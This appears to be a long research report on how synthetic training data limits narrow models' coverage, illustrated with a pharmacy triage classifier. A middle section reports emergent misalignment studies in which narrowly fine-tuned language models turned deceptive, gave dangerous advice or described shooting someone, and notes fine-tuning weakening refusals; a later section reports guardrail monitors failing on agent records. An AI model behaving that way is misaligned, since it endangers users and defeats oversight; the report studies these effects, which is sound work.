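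Real examples in which a shortcut fails can reveal that a model relies on it, but a couple of them aren't enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested several methods for correcting shortcuts. Most of its datasets had only two examples of each rare group, such as images in which the usual clue points to the wrong label. A model can classify two examples correctly by chance. Scores were much higher on the validation data than on the test data, and the researchers sometimes chose the wrong settings as a result.

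### When accuracy on familiar inputs predicts accuracy on new ones

Miller and colleagues found that models that did better on familiar data mostly did better on unfamiliar data too. If shortcuts dominated what models learn, the models that did best on familiar data would often do worst elsewhere. The researchers trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on a newly collected set with the same categories. Accuracy on the original test explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new one, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When plotted, all the models fell on the same line, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. Changing a model's settings, amount of training data or length of training only moved it along that line.

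If models' accuracy on data like their training data correlates closely with their accuracy on new data, that helps a developer rank the models, as the synthetic test scores discussed earlier do, but not estimate their real error rates. Accuracy on the new data was often substantially lower, and a developer needs labelled real inputs to measure the drop.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar data, including computer code, better than measures of the model's internal geometry did. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that models that are better on familiar data tend to be better on every new dataset, so results on any two new datasets will correlate for that reason alone. The researchers therefore control for performance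 on familiar data before testing whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another.

Accuracy on familiar inputs is sometimes a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from the Camelyon17 dataset. The models were about 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, but their accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so differences between random seeds can't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation between accuracy at familiar and new hospitals. Randomly altering the training images reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

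Miller and colleagues saw no case in which models that did better on familiar data did systematically worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that these cases can arise when the training data has both wrong labels and many features that are irrelevant to the task. Generated data may well have both, because generators mislabel some examples and leave traces of their style in all of them.

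An overall correlation can also hide a large group of inputs where the relationship is reversed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a new hospital system. Accuracy on the old and new images had a correlation of 0.86. But for 55,000 of the new images, about three-quarters, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate at the old hospitals tended to be less accurate on these images. The correlation was also negative for about half the new data in a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, but for only 6% in a set of sketches.

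Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would make the correlation negative, so they were likely to find some. Two checks suggest the result isn't just an effect of the search. The researchers selected the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on others, and neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified images showed the reversal. The chest X-ray subset also made some medical sense, because certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in it.

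*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets show the favourable pattern because they lack the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test. If so, the pattern is probably less common in real use than in published benchmarks.

A developer with generated training data may therefore use accuracy on familiar inputs to choose between models trained on the same generator's output but not, as shown earlier, to choose between generators. The developer should first confirm the ranking on a labelled sample of real inputs, separately for each important kind, because the X-ray result shows that an average can hide large differences between kinds. Without labelled real inputs, the developer can rely only on the general tendency.

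Developers can use unlabelled real inputs to estimate roughly how accurate a model is on them. Several methods do this from the model's outputs alone, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares them. On an image dataset without strong shortcuts, the average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the image category. The methods failed on datasets where a strong shortcut linked an irrelevant attribute to the label, which is the situation a developer most needs to detect.

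A model may rank unfamiliar inputs well but still classify them badly. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a fake-news classifier with 99% accuracy on a widely used collection of articles. Average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 on topics missing from its training data but was still 0.9964 on newer articles. The drop on new topics was moderate, but the classifier's threshold for calling an article fake no longer worked on them, and finding a new one would take labelled articles on those topics. A pharmacy classifier could similarly score carers' emergencies higher than their routine questions but place nearly all of the emergencies below the threshold for "urgent".

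Formal reliability guarantees have the same limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies systems that answer only when they are likely to be right, but each certificate applies only to the mix of inputs used to issue it. When 30% of requests were outside the system's scope, far more than in the original data, an outdated policy's precision was only 75.3%.

### Confidence far from the training data

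A classifier usually outputs a probability for each label, and developers often treat the highest probability as its confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a common type of network must assign high confidence to its predictions on some inputs that are nothing like its training data.

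The theorem deals with ReLU networks, in which each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every label's score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it steadily away from the training data. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing.

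Suppose there are two labels and the gap between their scores grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance. The usual formula turns a gap g into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). After 10 units, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. After 20 units, the confidence is 99.995%, though nothing about the input justifies this certainty. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only increases the distance at which it reaches the same confidence.

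Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. They therefore also measured confidence on images within the normal brightness range. They compared standard training on CIFAR-10 with a method that adds noise images and penalises confident answers on them. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

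| Images given to the network | Average confidence, standard training | Average confidence, trained with noise images |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the ten training categories | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The network trained in the standard way was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but the difference was too small to be of much use. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 71.5% of those from the 100 other categories.

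Training with noise images solved the problem for noise without increasing the error rate on familiar photographs. It also greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, but made almost no difference for photographs of classrooms or of the 100 other categories, which look more like the training data. Carers' messages would probably be similarly hard, because they mention the same medicines and symptoms as customers' messages. Training the classifier to be less confident on random strings of letters would therefore probably not make it less confident on carers' messages.

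A model can be designed to avoid high confidence on inputs far from its training data. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network, which bases its scores on distance to training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all labels when an input is far from every training example. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label for inputs unlike the training data and proves that this keeps confidence in the original labels from becoming arbitrarily high on such inputs.

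Newer architectures can behave differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Far from the data, these models settle on the same probabilities for every input. This prevents confidence from growing with distance, but the output indicates uncertainty only if those probabilities are fairly even. If they were 95% routine and 5% urgent, the model would label every message far from the data as routine with 95% confidence.

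Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover fine-tuned language models, because these models' attention layers don't divide the input space into regions with straight-line scores. The other results don't measure how confident such a model is on a kind of text it never trained on. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* provides indirect evidence. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on answers written by people or by other models. Most of the fine-tuned models' responses had a narrow range of perplexity, but a few were extreme outliers. They suggest that fine-tuning prepares a model for certain types of input, so it responds more erratically to others, but they didn't test this explanation. The pharmacy's developer would need to measure confidence on real messages of the kinds missing from the training data.

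### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

A general model fine-tuned for one job can still do many other things, and the fine-tuning can change how it does them. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning language models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same type of insecure code presented as teaching material.

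The reported rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. The replies were fluent and fitted the sentence, so the model had not simply become incoherent.

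The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed, so the same model trained on the same data can become misaligned in one run and show no measurable misalignment in another. Smaller models can also become misaligned, depending on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which Qwen3-32B showed no effect after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data.

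They also found that the models learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps and showed no significant misalignment at that point. Stopping early preserved an average of 93% of task performance across the seven affected runs, but only 75% and 87% in two of them. Some misalignment may still go undetected, and developers have to test unrelated behaviour during training to know when to stop.

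In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules and found no strong run that was both better aligned and at least as good a fit to the training data. The two results are compatible if stopping training early leaves a model nearly as good at the task but with a looser fit to the training examples. The study also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So the behaviour is partly predictable, at least for questions that a developer thinks to test.

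*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), describes three main explanations for this effect. Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona that the model already represents, the model may infer a harmful intention from the data, or the effect may come from the training process itself. The effect did not appear when the code was presented as teaching material, which favours the second explanation, because that code had similar flaws and only its apparent purpose differed. But researchers have tested the explanations on different models and datasets, so no experiment has yet shown which is correct.

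Domingues and colleagues also built a 3,202-item test that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It leaves out items from the training domain and tracks general ability, so that it doesn't count ordinary errors as misalignment. They applied it to eight open models and 13 training sets. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed; one might deceive people more while another gave more dangerous advice. They trained each combination of model and training set with only one seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

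Most developers of narrow models don't train on insecure code or bad advice. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers, misalignment was close to zero. But harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, fine-tuning on answers to ordinary questions made the Llama models more likely to comply with harmful requests, whether people or models wrote the answers. The human-written answers also tended to lower the quality of the models' replies. The synthetic answers preserved it, so harmful replies from models trained on them were potentially more useful to an attacker.

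### Wrong labels and unrequested actions

The pharmacy's classifier can only output "urgent" or "routine". It applies whatever rule it learned from other messages to a carer's message, and its labels may be close to random or consistently wrong. Either way, the failures are incorrect labels, which the developer can count in a labelled sample of real messages. Activation probes fail in the same way, as do fine-tuned language models with an output layer that can only choose between labels, however much the underlying model has learned.

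A fine-tuned model that writes text can fail in ways that nobody listed. Suppose the pharmacy used one to sort messages and draft replies. When a carer wrote that she couldn't wake her mother, the model might write a polite, fluent reply advising her to let her mother sleep. Unlike a wrong guess between two labels, this failure wouldn't show up in a test of sorting accuracy, so the developer would have to read the replies or have another model check them for particular kinds of harm.

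The two failures also arise on different inputs. A classifier may fail on messages unlike those it trained on. Narrow fine-tuning may make a general model misbehave on requests it used to handle well, such as a simple question about a friend. If the job only requires a label, restricting the model to a fixed set of labels prevents it from writing harmful replies, although it can still choose the wrong label.

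## Directing generation toward missing inputs

Once the pharmacy's developer knows that carers write in, they can easily fill that gap with one more prompt that generates 200 carers' messages. Collecting 200 real ones would require about 10,000 customer messages. The best argument for synthetic data is that developers can generate as many rare inputs as they want, rather than getting them only as often as they occur in a real sample. In principle, a generated set can therefore cover more kinds of input than a real sample of the same size.

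The hard part is finding out which inputs to ask for. That information can come from the developer's own list, a sample of real inputs, the narrow model's mistakes, or a reference work that experts compiled for another purpose.

### Listing what to cover

A developer can list the ways inputs vary and put a different combination in each prompt. Five values each for the sender, the language, the length and the reason for writing would give the pharmacy 625 combinations. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023) compares such attribute prompts with simple prompts that state only the label, mainly on datasets with many labels. Attribute prompts led to better classifiers, and they matched the simple prompts' results at 5% of the simple prompts' ChatGPT querying cost. Data from the simple prompts also had a marked regional bias.

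Personas and taxonomies are other forms of list. A persona is a short description of an imagined writer, such as a retired bus driver who looks after his wife. It sets several attributes at once in a sensible combination. A taxonomy arranges topics in a tree, and the generator writes examples for each branch. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method called GLAN that uses a taxonomy curated by people, and *TreeSynth* (2025) uses a tree to divide the space of possible examples.

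Lists of attributes increase variety but don't always bring generated texts closer to real ones. Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, measured the Wasserstein distance between the two. Attribute prompts reduced it from 0.192 to 0.037 for film reviews, but raised it from 0.047 to 0.091 for news stories and from 0.093 to 0.164 for product reviews. For news and products, adding the attribute-prompted texts to real training data still produced slightly better classifiers than adding texts from simple prompts, so the extra variety was useful even though the texts were further from the real ones.

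*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a handwritten list of personas or scenarios covers only what its designer anticipated. If the pharmacy's developer never thought of carers, none of the 625 combinations will include one. The developer could have the generator suggest values, and a method such as Verbalized Sampling may produce less typical ones, but the list is then limited to what the generator suggests.

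Asthana and colleagues propose learning the variety from real conversations instead. A small network first plans a conversation as a sequence of moves, such as a tutor's hint followed by a student's question. A language model then writes the text for each move. Plans score highly when their overall features and the order of their moves resemble those of real conversations. The planner is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its score. If three plans score 7, 2 and 1, the network should produce them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the score, would tend to produce only the first.

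The test was on mathematics tutoring, with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the text. The flow network scored 0.57 on a measure of how much of the real distribution the generated set covers. Reinforcement learning scored 0.17, and a language model that wrote whole conversations by itself scored 0.09. A separate set of real conversations scored 0.96.

They also ran synthetic-to-real tests. One classifier had to predict whether the student's confusion was resolved. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.65 with the flow network's data, 0.50 with the language model's and 0.79 with real data. Better overall coverage did not help a second classifier, which had to detect conversations that drifted off topic. It scored 0.89 with real training data but 0.48 to 0.50 with every synthetic set, and always choosing the most common answer gives 0.48.

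The flow network only partly resolves the objection. It replaces the designer's scenarios with 2,500 real tutoring conversations, but it also needs a list of 24 possible moves and a set of features that experts designed by hand. A move missing from the list can't appear in any plan. The pharmacy's developer couldn't use the method before the service opens.

### Matching a sample of real inputs

Ren and colleagues found that language models prompted without examples fail to reproduce all the features of real text, especially "imperfect" ones such as typos and incomplete sentences. Their method, SynAlign, has four steps:

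1. It gives every real example the same initial uncertainty. It picks the most uncertain example and its nearest neighbours, then lowers the uncertainty of similar ones, so that the next pick comes from a different part of the data.
2. A language model summarises the attributes of the chosen examples, such as their subject and writing style.
3. The language model writes new examples with those attributes.
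4. The method weights the new examples to bring their average embedding close to the real average, then resamples them according to the weights.

The first step matters most for coverage, because it makes the generator imitate unusual real examples as well as common ones. The fourth step can only change how often existing texts appear. Ren and colleagues' version of it also compares only averages, which can match even when the sets are very different.

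The researchers added the generated examples to the full real training set and fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.3% on film reviews, from 92.9% to 94.8% on news and from 82.0% to 83.8% on products. Adding a random selection of the same generated texts instead gave 92.9%, 94.3% and 82.0%. The gains are modest, and they don't show how well the generated examples would work alone, because BERT was also trained on all the real ones.

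Huawei's app store also used SynAlign to generate search queries that imitated patterns in real ones, including typos and fragments of app names. In a week-long trial, a search model trained on both real and generated queries brought in 2.9% more revenue per thousand impressions than one trained only on real queries.

This approach requires a real sample, and it covers only the kinds of input in that sample. Fine-tuning the generator on real data has the same limit. A kind that makes up 1 in 2,000 pharmacy messages would probably be absent from a sample of 500, so the generator would have no example of it to copy.

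### Generating from the model's mistakes

If the real sample has labels, the developer can also find out which gaps cause errors. In *Let's Synthesize Step by Step*, Wang, Zhou and Sachan (2023) train a small model on generated data, test it on real examples and collect its mistakes. For each mistake, they have a language model write a similar example with the same correct label. They add these examples to the training data, retrain the small model from scratch and repeat, typically for two rounds.

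Suppose the pharmacy's developer labels 500 real messages. At the error rates assumed earlier, the classifier would get about 28 wrong: 7 full sentences, 6 fragments, 12 mixed-language messages and 3 from carers. More than half of the new examples would then belong to kinds the generator had left out, although those kinds make up only a tenth of real messages. The developer wouldn't have to identify those kinds.

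The table shows DistilBERT's accuracy on real test data. In the second task, the model predicts whether a text contains the answer to a question, and in the third, whether one statement follows from another.

| Training data | Film reviews | Contains the answer | Follows from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated with the earlier ZeroGen method | 84.3% | 71.2% | 59.9% |
| Generated with the new prompts, without using mistakes | 86.9% | 73.7% | 65.7% |
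| Generated, with additions based on all real examples | 87.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Generated, with additions based on mistakes | 89.0% | 79.9% | 73.3% |
| Real examples only | 87.9% | 88.1% | 58.1% |

Imitating mistakes worked better than imitating the whole real set on all three tasks. However, Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in the datasets' original training data, which had about 25,000, 105,000 and 2,500 labelled examples. The second task shows that a developer with 105,000 real examples should train on them directly. The third task, with only 2,500, is closer to the situation the method is meant for. Training directly on those examples did little better than chance, while using them to guide generation added 15 points.

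The extra examples also improved a model trained on ZeroGen's film reviews, from 84.3% to 87.5%. Examples based on that model's own mistakes gave almost the same result, 87.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different ways of generating data leave similar gaps. They also report that tiny changes to the prompts could greatly reduce performance, so a developer should check each round on real examples not used in the generation.

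The mistakes used to direct generation must come from real inputs. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* mentions a related method, LLM2LLM, in which a larger model writes new examples based on a small model's errors. If a developer ran this loop only on generated data, it would find hard examples of the kinds already in that data but never a missing kind, such as a message from a carer.

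### Using several generators

A developer without real inputs could combine several generators, since each may leave out different things. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either one generator or four of similar size. The models trained on the mixture predicted human-written answers better, as measured by perplexity.

Mixing answers from four generators had a much smaller effect than using human answers. The researchers measured the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's answers under the original Llama, which is higher when the original model assigns those answers lower probability. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.38 after training on the mixture and 2.68 after training on human answers. The mixture raised perplexity by only about 6% as much as human answers did.

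People wrote all the questions in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether several generators would produce a wider range of inputs. The generators also differed in style and safety training, and Schaffelder and Gatt can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of diversity. Mehri and colleagues' comparison of simulated users provides more direct evidence. Even the best pair of simulators in that comparison closed only a small part of the gap to real users. Using a second generator takes little extra effort and is probably worthwhile, but it can't replace a sample of real inputs.

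### Selecting examples after generation

Generated sets often contain many near-copies of the same few examples. *Less is More* (Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive Coverage Sampling, which picks a small subset that represents most of the generated set. The method treats each example as a point in a graph and links two examples if their embeddings are similar enough. A chosen example covers itself and everything linked to it. The method repeatedly chooses the example that covers the most examples not yet covered.

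Suppose the pharmacy's developer has ten generated messages and wants to keep two. Messages 1 to 9 are full sentences, and message 10 is a fragment unlike any of the others.

| Message | Linked to | Number covered, including itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 10 | none | 1 |

There are no other links, so each remaining message covers at most three. The method first picks message 9, which covers five. Message 1 then adds two more (itself and message 2), for a total of seven. Messages 1 and 8 would have covered eight, so the greedy choice is slightly worse than the best pair.

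Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, according to Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. Suppose the best k examples cover B items. At every step, adding all k of them would close the gap between the current coverage and B, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of B, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. For two choices the limit is 25%, so greedy selection must cover at least six of the eight messages here. Feige adds that guaranteeing a better ratio than 63% in general is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

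The number of links depends on how similar two examples must be. Tavakkol and colleagues search for the strictest similarity threshold at which the chosen subset still covers a target share of the generated set. They set the target at 90% because, in preliminary tests, accuracy peaked with targets between 70% and 90% and fell when the subset had to cover everything. In the main tests, they fine-tuned BERT on texts from GPT-3.5 and tested it on human-written ones. About 10% of the generated texts, chosen this way, worked as well as the full set for judging sentiment, identifying relations between people or things, and labelling names.

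"Coverage" here means coverage of the generated set, not of real inputs. Like the filters described earlier, selection can't add carers' messages the generator never wrote. It can also remove the few unusual examples the generator did produce. The researchers note that uncovered examples are typically outliers or less informative, and dropping them helps if they are garbled. In the small example, however, the outlier is the only fragment, and greedy selection would not pick it until the fourth choice. A developer should therefore select separately within each known kind of input.

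### Going wider than reality

A developer who doesn't know exactly what real inputs will look like can sometimes generate a range wide enough to include them, an approach called domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table for a robot arm. They used only simulated images, giving the objects and background random, unrealistic textures and varying the lighting and camera position. The network located objects in real camera images to within about 1.5 centimetres.

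Billot and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to brain scans in *SynthSeg*. Their program starts from maps that label the brain structure at each point. For each synthetic scan, it deforms a map, gives every structure a random shade of grey, and varies the sharpness and resolution. Many of the resulting images look unlike any scan a hospital would produce. A network trained only on these images could outline brain structures in real scans without retraining, which the researchers demonstrated on 5,000 scans of six types, including CT, at ten resolutions.

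Both methods work because the developer can specify the range of variation. Lighting, texture, contrast and resolution are settings in a program, and the developer can set each range wider than what real cameras or scanners produce. The labels are also exact, because the program starts from the correct answer and draws the image from it. Because shades and textures vary independently of the answer, the network can't use them to predict it.

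The drawback is that most of the training data doesn't resemble real inputs. Suppose a simulator has five independent settings and real inputs fall evenly within half of each range. Only 1 in 32 (2⁵) generated examples then resembles a real one in all five settings, so the density ratio is 32. A simulator can easily make up for this by producing more examples.

SynthSeg still takes its anatomy from real brains, because its maps come from real scans. Random shades can't add a type of tumour that appears in none of the maps. Text is even harder to cover this way. The pharmacy's developer could cover a wide range of untidy typing with a program that randomly drops words, swaps letters and removes capitals, but no setting would cover all the situations in which people write to a pharmacy. The changes can also make a label wrong, for example by deleting the zero from "took 20 paracetamol".

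### Rare diseases and a medical database

The strongest evidence that generated data can widen coverage comes from RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to suggest diagnoses of rare diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases. The published reports covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the synthetic cases raised this to 32.84%.

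The researchers took the diseases and their symptoms from Orphanet instead of relying on the generator to supply them. Orphanet is a database in which experts record the signs of each rare disease and roughly how often each sign occurs. For every synthetic patient, the researchers' program selects up to three of the disease's common signs and includes others with a probability based on their recorded frequency. To make the case less tidy, it then replaces some signs with vaguer terms, swaps in a few from similar diseases and sometimes drops part of the list, as a busy doctor might.

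GPT-4o then writes the case from the signs without being given the name of the disease, which makes it less likely to write a textbook description. In a second round, it receives the name and corrects anything implausible. The program repeats this for up to 30 patients per disease. The database therefore determines what the data includes, and the language model mainly supplies the wording.

To measure the effect of the synthetic cases, the researchers trained versions of a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. They appear to have counted an answer as correct if the right disease was among the model's first five suggestions, their main measure throughout. The version trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08%, and the one trained only on real reports scored 37.58%. Adding synthetic cases to real ones raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for diseases with no real training cases.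 Accuracy also rose steadily as synthetic patients per disease increased from 1 to 30, although doubling the number improved the score by only about 6% in relative terms.

The test favoured synthetic data in one respect. The researchers took at most three test cases per disease from the published reports, so a disease with three reports counted as much as one with hundreds. The synthetic set was similarly balanced, while the real training reports were concentrated on better-known diseases. A test that reflected how often doctors see each disease might have favoured the real reports. But the researchers saw similar patterns on patient records from three outside datasets, so the balanced test probably doesn't explain the whole result.

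The rise from 3.5% to 32.84% is in the share of diseases with at least one training case, regardless of how many patients have them or how many forms each disease takes, so it also isn't a rise in coverage as defined earlier. Even so, it shows that a generator can fill gaps in collected data when a reliable outside source lists what is missing. The program couldn't generate patients for diseases the source didn't list, and nearly 2,000 rare diseases remain absent from the training data. The model did improve on test cases of diseases the program couldn't generate patients for, presumably because some of what it learned about other diseases carried over.

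A pharmacy developer could use a similar source, such as a poison centre's list of dangerous overdoses and their symptoms, to help the generated messages cover emergencies the developer had never heard of. The list wouldn't show that customers describe these emergencies in four-word fragments, or that the person writing is often someone other than the patient. The developer would still need real messages, or a check on whether a classifier trained on full sentences also works on other forms of message.

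## Safety consequences of unseen inputs

A poison centre's list can tell the pharmacy's developer which overdoses are dangerous, but some customers will still describe them in ways the classifier never trained on. An overall error rate makes this look like a small problem, because such messages are a small share of the total. However, many narrow models exist to catch dangerous cases, and for them a small gap in coverage may do a lot of damage. The argument has four premises:

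1. Harm concentrates in rare or odd inputs.
2. Generators produce too few of these inputs.
3. Tests written by the same generator have the same gap.
4. The model gives no sign that an input is unfamiliar.

If all four premises hold, the model fails most often where mistakes do the most harm, and its developer is the last to learn of these failures. Each premise has some support, but none holds in every case.

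### Where the harm lies

Suppose that emergencies make up 2% of the pharmacy's full-sentence questions, 10% of fragments, 5% of mixed-language messages and 60% of messages from carers. Then 1,000 real messages include 50 emergencies: 14 in full sentences, 20 in fragments, 4 in mixed languages and 12 from carers. The two kinds missing from the training data, mixed-language messages and messages from carers, make up 10% of messages but 32% of emergencies, so weighting messages by harm lowers coverage from 90% to 68%.

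In the same figures, two-thirds of the emergencies still arrive in kinds of message that the generator produces, and mixed-language messages are no more dangerous than average. An input can be rare and harmless, so a developer has to estimate the harm for each kind separately. Emergencies are most likely to be concentrated in the kinds of message the generator misses when the emergency changes the input. For example, a customer who feels faint types less, and somebody else has to write for a customer who has lost consciousness.

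### Rare cases in generated and real data

Generators tend to write typical examples, and Apartsin and Aperstein argue that rare and dangerous medical cases are the hardest to generate faithfully, because the generator has seen the fewest examples of them. Many generators also refuse to write the harmful content that safety classifiers must learn to recognise, so Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used an uncensored generator in *UNIGUARD*. Losing rare cases can have serious effects, as when repeated training on generated reports tripled how often a chest X-ray model falsely reassured doctors.

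The best defense of synthetic data is that real datasets miss rare cases too. A developer who knows about a rare kind of input can generate more examples of it. Synthetic cases gave RaDaR training examples, missing from published reports, for many ultra-rare diseases. Developers can only prepare a model for some dangers this way, because waiting for enough real cases would mean letting patients come to harm. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, accept simulating rare, high-risk situations as a legitimate reason to use synthetic data.

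This reply works for dangers that somebody has named. For dangers nobody has named, real data has an advantage. A random sample of real messages will eventually include every kind that customers send if it keeps growing, while a generator may keep omitting the same kinds. Real data can also have lasting gaps, for example if every record comes from one hospital.

### What a generated test can and can't show

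Apartsin and Aperstein write that a model tested only on synthetic messages "has been measured against a world its own family generated". Testing on a different generator's output helps only where the two generators omit different kinds of messages. A judge model that shares the generator's blind spots may also approve the result.

Generated tests are still useful for finding faults. If the pharmacy's classifier puts a realistic generated message about an overdose in the routine queue, the developer has found something to fix, whatever the test set leaves out. Passing a generated test is weaker evidence than failing one, and generated tests can't show how often the classifier will fail on real messages.

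### Confidence in unfamiliar formats

If a classifier became less confident on unfamiliar inputs, its falling confidence would give some warning of failure. The earlier results on overconfidence came mostly from image classifiers. Pham and colleagues tested guardrail models, narrow models that screen the inputs or outputs of an AI system for harm. Most guardrail models train on single prompts and responses. The tests instead used records of an AI agent's actions, agent behaviour that may violate a given policy, and exchanges judged by a user-defined policy.

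The table gives F1 out of 100, with expected calibration error in brackets. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, taken across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 50% of them are correct, that group's gap is 40 points.

| Classifier | Agent records | Policy violations | User-defined policies |
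|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 (49.2) | 4.3 (41.4) | 56.7 (39.5) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| PolicyGuard, 4 billion | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) |

On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, the small Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 66 to 86 and a calibration error below 10 points. On agent records its F1 was 9.8, so it caught fewer than 10% of the harmful cases, or fewer than 10% of its alarms were correct, or both. PolicyGuard did very well on the task it was built for but failed on agent records. Every public guardrail in the comparison had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the three tests.

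Developers can reduce the problem by training on generated data, as Pham and colleagues did with their model, UniGuard. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a generator to rewrite each one as a longer conversation, an agent's record and a record of several agents working together. They fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard model on all the versions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised F1 on agent records from 9.8 to 46.7. Training the model to represent versions of the same case similarly, and penalising it for unjustified confidence, raised F1 to 66.4 and cut calibration error to 7.9 points. Its F1 on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

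This is good evidence that generated examples can fill a gap that the developer has identified. It is weaker evidence about formats that nobody anticipated, because the training data included agent records, though in different formats from the test's. The tests used benchmarks rather than live traffic, and the researchers don't claim that UniGuard can handle new areas of harm or new tools.

### A monitor reported as 95% effective

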